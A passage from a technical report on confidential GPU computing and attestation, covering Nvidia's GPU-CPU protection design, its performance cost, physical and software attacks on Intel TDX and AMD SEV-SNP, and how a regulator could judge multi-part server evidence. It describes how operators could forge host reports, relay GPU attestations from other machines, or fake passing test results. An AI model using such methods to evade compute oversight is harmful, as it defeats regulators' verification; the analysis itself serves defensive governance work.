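Rollback protection doesn't help if the hole in version 5 has already exposed the attestation key. Under DICE, a key stolen from version 5 can't sign as version 6, as long as the measurements used to derive the key differ between the two. But the thief can keep signing reports as version 5 from any computer, even after the GPU is updated, so the verifier must also reject all version 5 reports. If the hole exposed the fused secret or the device identity key, no update can repair the damage, and Nvidia would have to revoke that GPU's certificate.

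## How does a host processor extend its protection to a GPU?

A GPU with sound firmware and a safe key still carries out whatever commands its driver sends. The driver runs on the host CPU, and every program, dataset and command meant for the GPU passes through the host's memory before crossing the PCIe connection. Anyone who controls the host can copy a model on its way to the GPU or change the commands. In an H100's ordinary mode, an administrator can also use PCIe to read and change the GPU's memory and the control registers that hold its settings.

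Confidential GPU computing closes these routes by joining a protected GPU to a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Nvidia's version, introduced with the H100, depends on the CPU's protection. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection.

### The CPU's half

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides the processor and memory among them. An ordinary hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines it runs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are CPU features that prevent this.

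*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's design. A small separate processor on the CPU die generates an encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. Circuits in the memory controller use that key to encrypt the machine's data on its way to the memory chips, and the hypervisor never gets the key. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from replacing a new encrypted page of memory with an old one, so the CPU also tracks which virtual machine each page belongs to and detects such swaps. When the virtual machine starts, the small processor hashes the machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key derived from the chip's fuses.

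Intel gives most of this work to the TDX Module, software that runs in a protected mode of the main CPU. According to Schambach and colleagues, a separate protected program then signs the module's report, which a verifier can check against Intel's certificates.

The CPU's report can also cover the part of the Nvidia driver that the GPU's report leaves out. In a confidential setup, that part runs inside the guest (the virtual machine and its software), so the CPU's measurement covers it as long as the measured image either contains the driver or checks it before loading it.

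The measurement describes the guest at launch, but people who can log in can change the guest afterwards. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many cloud companies use to manage workloads, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system therefore releases decryption keys only to an application that has itself passed a check. A regulator relying on a launch measurement would need an approved image that lets nobody log in.

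### Bringing up the GPU

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline the startup sequence, and Gu and colleagues fill in much of the detail for the H100:

1. The host's administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. The GPU goes through secure boot, sets aside a protected region of its memory, and blocks most access from PCIe.
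3. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it.
4. The driver in the guest opens an SPDM session with the GPU. They agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that works even if others are listening. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
5. Software in the guest requests the GPU's signed report and checks it.
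6. If the report passes, the guest can set the GPU to "ready", and programs can run on it.
7. Before the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU's state is cleared, and its keys are destroyed.

Gu and colleagues tested the barrier in step 2 by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register space, as a hostile host might. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned a value other than zero or an error, but in confidential mode only 1,042 positions did. Nvidia doesn't publish what those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

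### Bounce buffers

Once both halves are running, they can't exchange data directly, because the CPU keeps devices out of the guest's private memory and the GPU keeps the CPU out of its protected region. Nvidia instead uses a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory that both sides can use. To send a model to the GPU, the driver encrypts it in private memory and copies the encrypted data to the buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks it, and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results come back the same way.

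Someone on the host who reads the buffer finds only encrypted data. The encryption method, AES-GCM, gives each message a tag that nobody can compute without the key, so the receiver notices any alteration. Each side also counts messages and uses the count in the encryption. If an attacker resends a recorded message, the tag check fails because the receiver's count has increased.

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between an AMD host and an H100 to see whether the protection was complete. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands but left much of the bookkeeping data around them unencrypted, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host could use this data to monitor the driver's activity, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands. The time that large transfers took also revealed their size. The researchers reported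 their findings to Nvidia, but could not determine whether the path for users' own programs and data was safe, because the software that handles it is closed-source.

### Direct access

Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt and copy everything that passes through them. Newer standards would let the GPU read and write the guest's private memory directly. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a PCIe feature, encrypts traffic in hardware at both ends of a link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine. Intel calls its implementation TDX Connect, and AMD calls its SEV-TIO.

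In this design, a trusted component on the CPU side uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the guest, which makes the final decision. If the guest accepts the GPU, the GPU's PCIe packets are marked as trusted, and the CPU's memory hardware lets them into the private memory that the guest has opened to the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards.

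Direct access also requires the guest to trust the GPU more. A GPU with corrupted firmware can misuse only what the guest sends it when they use bounce buffers, but with direct access it could also read or alter the guest's private memory.

Systems shipping today use bounce buffers. Intel said in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors already supported TDX Connect in hardware, but that host operating systems and devices would likely add support later that year. The first Linux kernel with basic support for PCIe link encryption appeared in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues found that the release notes for Nvidia's 590 driver still listed only bounce buffers. A June 2026 benchmark on Xeon 6 and Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100's, used a newer driver but still had no TDISP. *CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, described TDISP as not yet widely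 available commercially.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

The H100 and H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, keep code and data unencrypted in fast memory inside the chip's package while working on them. Software on the host can't access this memory, so an attacker would have to open the package to read it, and Nvidia's threat model excludes that kind of attack.

At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100. Nvidia later added a Protected PCIe mode, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia says attestation in this mode covers the switches too. For speed, Nvidia left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. An operator who could tap those links might be able to read or change the data on them, even though the PCIe traffic is protected.

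Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, have circuits for encrypting NVLink, but the software took longer. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink disappeared when they started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and was told that a later release would support it. NVLink encryption was working by June 2026.

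Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing from the server to the rack. Its main product, the NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs, and StorageReview reports that every connection among them is encrypted. It has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. These descriptions come from Nvidia's launch material, not from an outside study like Gu and colleagues' examination of the H100.

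| Generation | Largest protected group | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct access planned | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin (NVL72) | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In a Blackwell server with Xeon processors, Intel vouches for the CPU and Nvidia for the GPU. Nvidia makes both in an NVL72, so stolen Nvidia keys or flawed Nvidia firmware could presumably undermine both. Windows Report's *Intel Confirms Xeon 6 SoCs Powers NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Systems* describes a smaller Rubin machine with Intel hosts, so buyers will still be able to get a mixed system.

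### What it costs

An operator will resist a rule that requires confidential mode if the mode wastes much of its hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements for Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid, who worked at the company Confidential.ai, used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. They ran each job with confidential computing on and off, keeping the same disks and GPUs. They did not test whether the protection holds.

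| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a small model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Running a larger model on one GPU, modified software | About 1% less in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned | 1.5% less |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% less |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% less |
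| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% more time |

The GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower. On a single GPU, most of the slowdown came from communication between the serving software and the GPU. Each piece of work that the CPU submitted took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted channel. In one test, the software submitted about 185 pieces for each step of generating text, which adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 that Asad and Grunseid measured on a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the pieces into fewer submissions removes most of this delay. Standard software also made the GPU wait while each result went back through the bounce buffer, and moving that copy to a background task fixed the problem.

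With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduced bandwidth by 11–18% in direct copies between GPUs, despite the forum reply's prediction of no performance loss. Training slows down more than running a finished model because the GPUs exchange more data. The 10–13% slowdown applies to a common 16-bit number format. With a more compact 8-bit format, training took 24% longer.

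Earlier results vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reported losses of 4–8% on the H100. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues measured a 63% loss of throughput when an 8-billion-parameter model handled one request at a time and a 35% loss when it handled 64 together. Asad and Grunseid's findings may explain this variation, because a fixed delay per step slows small models and small batches the most.

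The benchmark covered only one server, but large training runs use many. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, and confidential mode blocks it on this hardware. Data for another server has to go through the bounce buffer to the CPU, across the network, and through a second CPU and bounce buffer. In bulk transfers, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU reached about 10 gigabytes a second at best, because one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. Nobody has published the overhead for a cluster of thousands of Blackwell servers, but it could be far above 13%. A rule requiring confidential mode for the largest training runs would therefore be premature on that hardware.

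### Whom it protects

The goals of confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, are to prevent the host from reading or altering a tenant's code and data, and to prevent devices attached to the PCIe or memory connections from leaking them. It is thus meant to protect the tenant from the operator. A rule on AI chips may instead be aimed at the tenant, or at an owner who is also the only user.

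If a government required cloud companies to notice when a customer starts a large training run, confidential mode would hide much of what they would look at. The GPU's performance counters, which can show how it is being used, are off except in a special mode for developers, and Nvidia's tools for analyzing GPU programs stop recording them. A usage meter that read the counters from outside would therefore fail in confidential mode, which makes the GPU more trustworthy to its user. The company could still measure electricity use, and the unprotected bookkeeping that Gu and colleagues found might reveal something about the workload. But they recommend that Nvidia encrypt it, so a regulator shouldn't rely on it.

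If the owner of the server at site S trains its own models there, it controls both the host and the guest. It can leave confidential mode off to avoid the slowdown, or turn it on only for inspections. Leaving it on wouldn't restrict the owner much either, because in the sequence Nvidia describes, the guest checks the GPU without being checked in return. A genuine GPU will work for any virtual machine the owner starts, whatever software it runs.

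Enforcing a rule also requires a check in the other direction. The GPU would have to stay idle until someone outside had seen the guest's report and approved it, much as in the CNAS proposal for operating licenses. The "ready" setting is already roughly this kind of switch, but the guest controls it. Giving that control to a regulator would require new firmware from Nvidia and protection against an owner who runs the GPU in ordinary mode.

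The existing design is more useful if the regulator's own program is the tenant. Gu and colleagues mention that confidential computing lets parties who don't trust each other run a joint AI workload without exposing their private data. For example, a regulator and an AI company could agree on a program that tests the company's model, and each could check the program's measurement before supplying anything secret. The company couldn't see the tests, and the regulator would receive only the agreed results. Similar commercial uses already exist. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes networks in which customers run work on machines whose owners they don't trust, often with Intel CPUs and Nvidia's confidential GPUs.

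This arrangement would also help with two parts of the claim about site S. The CPU's report would cover the software that talks to the GPUs. One guest would also have an encrypted session with each of the eight GPUs, which is better evidence that they are together than eight separate reports, although combining evidence from two vendors brings its own problems. The arrangement would not show where the server is, or what the GPUs do when the guest isn't running. The regulator also couldn't force the guest to run. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that availability is not among TDX's security objectives, because the host can always withhold the resources a guest needs. A regulator could treat a missing report as a violation, but only if it knew which GPUs should be reporting.

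The operator's physical access is a harder problem. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead observe that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building. AMD's design protects against that company's software but assumes the company won't attack the hardware, which a regulator can't assume. This also leaves a gap between the two vendors' protections. Nvidia aims to stop devices on the memory bus from leaking data, but the CPU has to protect the host's memory, and AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus from its threat model. Researchers have already shown that such attacks are practical.

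## What is GPU evidence worth when the host processor is broken?

A server's working memory sits outside the CPU, on modules that plug into the main board. Confidential virtual machines store their data there encrypted, and only the CPU has the key. In 2025, two groups of researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot, on the wires that carry the encrypted data. They extracted secrets from protected programs without breaking the cipher.

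### Three attacks on memory

In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. SGX is an older relative of TDX that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the equipment cost under $1,000 and the team obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used the key to forge reports that Intel's verification software accepted. With one of these reports, they joined the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and obtained the network's shared secret.

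A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium disclosed Battering RAM the same month and said its device cost under 50 euros. WireTap's interposer only read memory traffic, but Battering RAM's alters it so that two memory addresses lead to the same place, which lets an attacker reach protected data through the second address. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but only on DDR4 memory.

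In October, the WireTap researchers extended their attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. On an AMD machine, the researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD's newest defense against the software version of this attack was enabled. On an Intel machine, they extracted the attestation key, and Intel's service rated that machine "UpToDate", its highest trust level.

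### Why encryption was not enough

The memory encryption in these CPUs is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can't read the text but can see when a value repeats. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, anyone who learns which encrypted text stands for "yes" can read every later answer. Chuang and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They matched encrypted values they could identify against those that appeared while Intel's software was signing, and worked out the key from the matches.

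The encryption also lacks protection against replay, so the CPU can't tell whether the data it decrypts from memory is the latest version. AMD's ownership records stop a hypervisor from swapping an old page back in, but an interposer changes data outside the CPU, after those checks.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had both protections but covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped them in its server CPUs so that SGX could cover up to a terabyte. The company has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so CPUs already in data centers will stay vulnerable.

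De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited the missing replay protection on DDR5 in *DDRop* (September 2026). Their interposer costs $159 in parts, can be installed within minutes, and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down. It discards selected writes, so the CPU then reads old data as if it were new. On a TDX server, they started their own virtual machine and overwrote its launch measurement with that of an approved one. The CPU then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack steals no key, so revoking keys would not help.

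### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also tested how a stolen Intel key affects Nvidia's attestation. They attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs inside TDX virtual machines. They ran two dstack applications, a coding notebook and a chat interface for a language model, without any hardware protection. Both still passed Nvidia's attestation because the researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own.

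The GPU report was genuine, and nobody had extracted the GPU's key. To see which link failed, consider what a user of a confidential GPU needs to know:

1. A genuine GPU with approved firmware answered the request.
2. A confidential virtual machine started from an approved image.
3. That virtual machine is the one using that GPU.

Nvidia's key supports the first statement, and Intel's key supports the second. No key directly supports the third, which follows from how the approved image behaves. Its software opens a session with the GPU attached to it, asks for a report, and passes on only that report. With Intel's key, the researchers could sign the second statement for a virtual machine that didn't exist. Their own software could then pass on a report from any GPU they could reach.

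A fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer and return the answer from that computer's GPU. Direct access between CPU and GPU wouldn't prevent it either, because a remote verifier has only the CPU's report as evidence that the CPU checked the GPU. A verifier can require a tighter link between the two reports, but if that link relies on the CPU's signature, it fails once the CPU's key leaks.

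An attacker can also read the memory of a genuine virtual machine. The driver inside it holds the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, so whoever reads them can decrypt a model on its way there, even if the GPU's own defenses work perfectly.

### Outside the threat model

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It had given the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope, and lists the affected DDR5 processors as 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. The server with eight B200s that Asad and Grunseid benchmarked has Xeon 6 processors.

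The vendors' case is reasonable for cloud computing. The Ritual essay points out that an attacker at a large cloud company's data center would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data, and that any of the people involved might talk. Flashbots, which develops one of the blockchain systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked, replied that the researchers had used a lab machine and that its production systems needed no changes. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research.

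Customers may not know about the exclusion, though. Wombatech (2025) collected examples of companies describing the technology without mentioning it. Meta, for example, promised protection against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware."

The vendors' argument fails at site S, where the suspect employs the guards and its technicians open servers every day for ordinary repairs. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a government could compel access, which matters if the regulator is in another country and the operator's government sides with the operator.

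Inspections would help against some of these attacks. An operator using DDRop has to leave the interposer in place while the attack runs, so a surprise visit might find it. But TEE.fail has to succeed only once per machine, after which the operator can remove the interposer and keep the key. An inspector who arrives later will find an ordinary server.

### Old firmware on the host

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an advisory published on August 11, 2026 and numbered AMD-SB-3033, describes a way researchers found to run their own code on the small security processor that manages memory keys and signs reports. According to the server maker Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026), AMD patched the flaw in 2024, but rolling the firmware back to an older version can expose it again. The advisory covers AMD's server processors from the EPYC 7003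 series, the first with SEV-SNP, to the 9005 series.

The attack requires physical access, and AMD classed it as outside the threat model. AMD fixed it anyway as "defense-in-depth", releasing the updates between November 2025 and April 2026. So AMD sometimes fixes more than it promises to under its threat model. A firmware update was enough here because the flaw was in firmware, but fixing deterministic memory encryption requires a new chip design.

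For a regulator, this is the same rollback problem as with the GPU, but on the host, and its policy again has to require the fix. AMD lists a "Platform Info" bit beside each update, presumably so that a verifier can check whether a host has the update. Checking version numbers may not be enough, because the update for the EPYC 7003 series didn't change the boot loader's version number.

Some attacks on AMD hosts don't require opening the server. AMD derives the key that signs its reports from a root secret in the CPU's fuses and the firmware's version number, so that old firmware can't sign as new firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret from an EPYC 7003 processor with software alone. They used a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code, and could then recover the secret because AMD had protected the fuses against reading but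 not against writing. Anyone who has the secret can compute the signing key for every firmware version and make an outdated host report itself as fully patched.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge valid reports. The vendors' reply about physical access doesn't apply to these two attacks, because they require control of the host's software, and SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from whoever has that control.

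### Lists of known machines

The memory attacks need access to the server, so one response is to accept reports only from machines in trusted facilities. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual CPUs known to be in secure places.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) presents a tool for checking that a CPU belongs to a particular organization. The organization reads the unique identifier of each of its CPUs and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the CPU's report as usual, then confirms that the identifier in it matches a certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. A thief can't pass this check with a key stolen from another CPU, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the CPU it came from. Sakurai also compares two vendor schemes. AMD lets registered cloud companies install a signing key that identifies them, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let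 an owner vouch for its own Intel machines. In a project called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a given machine.

Blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid report join, but the attacks made them reconsider. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

These schemes protect against outsiders. Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the organization's machines and leaves the organization to guard them. If the operator of site S signed the list, the list would include the operator's own CPUs, which it can tamper with.

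A regulator could sign the list instead, after an inspection. The operator could then no longer pass off a CPU bought elsewhere as one at site S, and it would need 1,000 stolen keys to fake 1,000 servers, because each key could stand in for only one listed server. The Ritual essay gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail, so the extractions would take one technician some 250 hours, plus the time to open and close the machines. A company with a billion dollars' worth of GPUs could afford that, though it would be a nuisance. The list would also go out of date whenever a machine moved, unless some other evidence showed which building it was in.

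### What survives at site S

Suppose the operator of the server at site S can forge its CPU's reports, but hasn't extracted any GPU's key.

| Part of the claim | Does the evidence survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "genuine" | Yes | Each GPU signs with its own key, which Nvidia certified |
| "these eight" | No | The GPUs that answered may be in other machines |
| "run approved firmware" | Yes, for the GPUs' firmware at the time of measurement; no, for the driver | The GPU measures its own firmware, but evidence about the driver comes from the CPU |
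| "stand at site S" | In part | A signed, timed reply still limits the GPU's distance, but location estimates from the server's own data are worthless |
| "do not serve a training run above the threshold" | No evidence to lose about other servers; evidence about this one's software goes | A forged report can name any program |

The timing check still works when the host processor is broken, because relaying a request to a GPU in another country can only add delay. An inspector's record also remains useful if the inspector read the serial numbers off the GPU modules. If the inspector asked the server for a list instead, the server could have returned identifiers from GPUs somewhere else.

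GPU evidence alone can therefore still support an export rule. A regulator can check whether 10,000 particular chips exist and are outside a certain country by querying each one, because a compromised host can block the responses but can't forge them. A rule about what the chips are computing requires a trustworthy host or some new mechanism inside the GPU.

A broken host processor most weakens the joint testing arrangement, in which a regulator and an AI company check each other's programs before supplying secrets. If the company owns the building, it could read the regulator's tests from the host's memory and train its model to pass them. It could also skip the tests, run a program that always prints a passing score, and forge a report that gives the measurement of the agreed program.

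## How should a verifier judge evidence from a server with many parts?

A verifier checking the server at site S will receive eight signed reports from the GPUs, at least one from the host, and perhaps more from network cards and switches. Even if every report is genuine, the claim about the server can be false, so the verifier needs a procedure that also covers reports that are missing, outdated or from the wrong machine.

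### Who produces, judges and uses evidence

In 2023 the IETF published a common vocabulary for attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines each role by what it produces and uses.

| Role | Task | Who might hold it at site S |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | Each GPU, and the confidential virtual machine on the host |
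| Endorser | Vouches that an attester can produce sound evidence, usually with a certificate | Nvidia for the GPUs, Intel or AMD for the CPUs |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Nvidia for GPU firmware, and whoever built the host's software image |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence against the reference values and a policy | The regulator's own service, or a vendor's |
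| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to decide something | The agency that renews the operator's license |

The verifier can report specific findings instead of a yes or no. For example, it might state that a GPU is genuine and runs version 5 of its firmware, and the agency would then decide whether version 5 is good enough. This way, the agency needs to trust only the verifier's signature instead of checking every chip vendor's. Until the agency has a satisfactory result, it treats the server as non-compliant.

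A result can reach the agency by two routes. In the "passport model", the operator sends evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows it to the agency, as a traveler shows a passport. In the "background-check model", the operator sends the evidence to the agency, which forwards it to the verifier. An agency that distrusts the operator should prefer the background-check model, because under the passport model the operator could get a passing result on Monday, change the machine, and still show that result on Friday.

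Birkholz and colleagues also warn against treating an endorsement as permission. A company may want to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, Nvidia's certificate shows that a GPU is genuine, but the regulator still needs its own list of the GPUs allowed at site S.

### Layers and parts

RFC 9334 distinguishes two ways a device can have more than one thing to measure. One is layered attestation, in which each stage measures the next, as in DICE. A verifier therefore has to check the stages from the bottom up and discard the evidence from every stage above the first failure.

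A composite device has several parts that each produce their own evidence. The RFC's example is a large network router with several slots, of which only the main one can communicate with the verifier. The main slot, which the RFC calls the lead attester, collects evidence from the other slots, adds a description of the router's layout, and sends everything to the verifier. If one slot fails, the evidence from the others is still good, but the verifier has to establish that all of it came from one router.

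The server at site S is a composite device made up of a host and eight GPUs. Each GPU is layered internally, because its startup code measures its firmware.

The RFC doesn't settle whether every part signs for itself, or who judges the parts. Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, sort the possibilities into classes, of which three matter most here:

- The parts sign nothing, and the lead attester measures them and signs for all of them.
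- Each part signs its own evidence, and the lead attester forwards it without judging it.
- The lead attester judges the parts itself and forwards only its verdicts.

Forwarded verdicts suit a regulator least, because software on the operator's machine produces them. The draft allows the lead attester to include that software in its evidence, so a remote verifier can at least check which program produced the verdicts.

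Richardson and colleagues separate the verifier that judges a component ("le petit") from the one that judges how the components are arranged ("le grand"). Nvidia's service can act as the component verifier for a GPU. There is less guidance on judging the arrangement, and the draft's diagrams have "Binding=?" where they should show what ties the parts' evidence together. In August 2026 Richardson and colleagues withdrew the text from the draft and moved the work to the IETF working group's wiki.

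### Parts that sign nothing

In older computers, the main processor could read an expansion card's memory directly and so measure the card without its help. A modern PCIe device has its own firmware between its memory and the rest of the machine. Richardson and colleagues point out that this firmware can present whatever the lead attester expects to find. The host therefore can't verify a network card by inspecting it from outside, and a card without its own signing key stays unverified.

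Cables, power supplies and ordinary memory modules don't produce signed reports. Neither does a memory interposer, so no set of signed reports will reveal one. The verdict should list such parts as "not covered" so that nobody later mistakes the absence of a complaint for a pass. An inspector would have to look at them.

### The appraisal, step by step

A verifier today has to query each device in a server separately and combine the replies into a description of the whole server. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, a draft by Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad of Microsoft and Nvidia, dated September 1, 2026, proposes putting the evidence in a single package instead. The IETF has not adopted the draft.

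In one design, a lead attester, such as a root-of-trust chip on the main board, signs a message containing the verifier's random number, its own measurements, and a hash of the evidence from each device. The devices' original signed reports accompany this message. If someone alters a report, it no longer matches its hash, and they would need the lead attester's key to sign a new hash.

Adapted to the server at site S, the whole appraisal might go as follows:

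1. Before any check, write an inventory. It gives the identity of every part that should be in the server, the oldest firmware version allowed for each, and the parts that can't sign.
2. Send one fresh random number, which every part must sign, and set a time limit.
3. Compare the parts in the package with the inventory.
4. Check the lead attester's signature and certificates, then the hashes, and then each part's own signature and certificates. Use root certificates obtained from somewhere other than the package, and check that no vendor has revoked any of the others.
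5. Confirm that each part's report contains the random number.
6. Compare the measurements with the reference values, and the versions with the minimums.
7. Look for evidence that the parts are in the same machine.
8. Apply the policy, give a verdict on each part of the claim, and keep the original evidence.

The verifier needs to check each device's signature and the random number in each report, even though the lead attester's signature covers all the reports. Sun and colleagues assume that untrusted software collects the reports and passes their hashes to the lead attester, which signs what it receives. Without checking each device's signature, the verifier could accept a report that the collecting software made up. Without checking the random numbers, it could accept today's report from the main board combined with last month's from a GPU.

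The inventory matters most, because the lead attester's signature doesn't prove that the collection was complete. If the collecting software leaves out the eighth GPU, the package is still consistent, and only a comparison with an independent list exposes the gap. The regulator therefore needs an inventory from a source other than the operator, such as the vendor's shipping records or an inspector's notes.

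The inventory also has to identify each individual GPU. If it listed only "eight H100s" for each server, the GPUs in one server could supply the evidence for ten servers, one after another.

### Seven GPUs pass and one doesn't

If seven of the eight GPUs pass every step, the verifier can conclude that those seven are genuine and were running approved firmware when they measured it. The original claim about all eight has failed. The verifier's conclusion about the eighth GPU depends on what evidence, if any, it received from that GPU.

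| Evidence for the eighth GPU | What follows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Nothing. The GPU may be broken, unplugged or sold, or the operator may be blocking its reply | Count it as unaccounted for, and ask for a repair record or the module itself |
| Valid report, but firmware below the minimum | Something with this GPU's key replied, but the firmware is not approved | Set a deadline for the update, then demand a new report |
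| Valid report from a GPU that isn't on the inventory | A genuine GPU replied, and the expected one is missing | Look for both identities in the records of other sites |
| Valid report with an old random number | The GPU existed when it signed, and its present state is unknown | Treat it as no report |
| Report with an invalid signature | Somebody altered the report, or something is faulty | Repeat the check with a new number, then inspect |

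An outdated GPU also puts "genuine" in doubt if the flaw in its old firmware exposes the signing key.

How the verifier should treat the other seven GPUs depends on its purpose. An export regulator can count them as present, since each one signed its own evidence. A customer about to load a secret model should reject the whole server, because GPUs working on the same job exchange data, and a compromised one would receive some of it.

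A missing report is also ambiguous, and the ambiguity grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 eight-GPU servers, and 1% of the GPUs fail to report at any moment for innocent reasons. The chance that a given server has at least one missing report is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so nearly 100 servers fail each check. An operator who had sold 50 GPUs could hide the loss among the 100 that fail to report for innocent reasons.

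A regulator that penalizes every failure will punish honest operators. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and that large AI machines need almost every component working. It would be better to track each GPU over time. A GPU that sends no attestation today is probably being repaired, but the operator should have to show an inspector any GPU that has sent none for, say, 60 days.

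### Genuine reports from the wrong machines

Step 7 is the hardest. Suppose an operator has 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and only one server runs the approved host software. All 800 GPUs run approved firmware, so all 800 GPU reports are genuine. If the verifier checks each report separately, the operator can pair each set of eight GPU reports with a host report from the one good server, and all 100 servers pass. The inventory stops this crude version of a mix-and-match attack, because the same CPU identity appears 100 times.

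A relay attack is harder to stop. The server at site S forwards the verifier's challenge to an honest machine elsewhere and returns that machine's answer. The random number in the challenge doesn't prevent this, as the attack on dstack showed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their package ties an identity to a label such as "env.gpu.0" but doesn't show which physical slot the GPU is in or prevent a relay on the bus. They leave both problems to additional hardware.

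The most common remedy is to include a hash of the GPU reports in the CPU's report. Reports from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP have a 64-byte field that software in the guest can fill with any data. The guest requests a report from each GPU, hashes the eight reports together with the random number, and puts the hash in this field. The CPU then signs it along with the guest's launch measurement. A verifier that recomputes the hash will detect whether anyone has swapped a GPU report after the guest hashed them.

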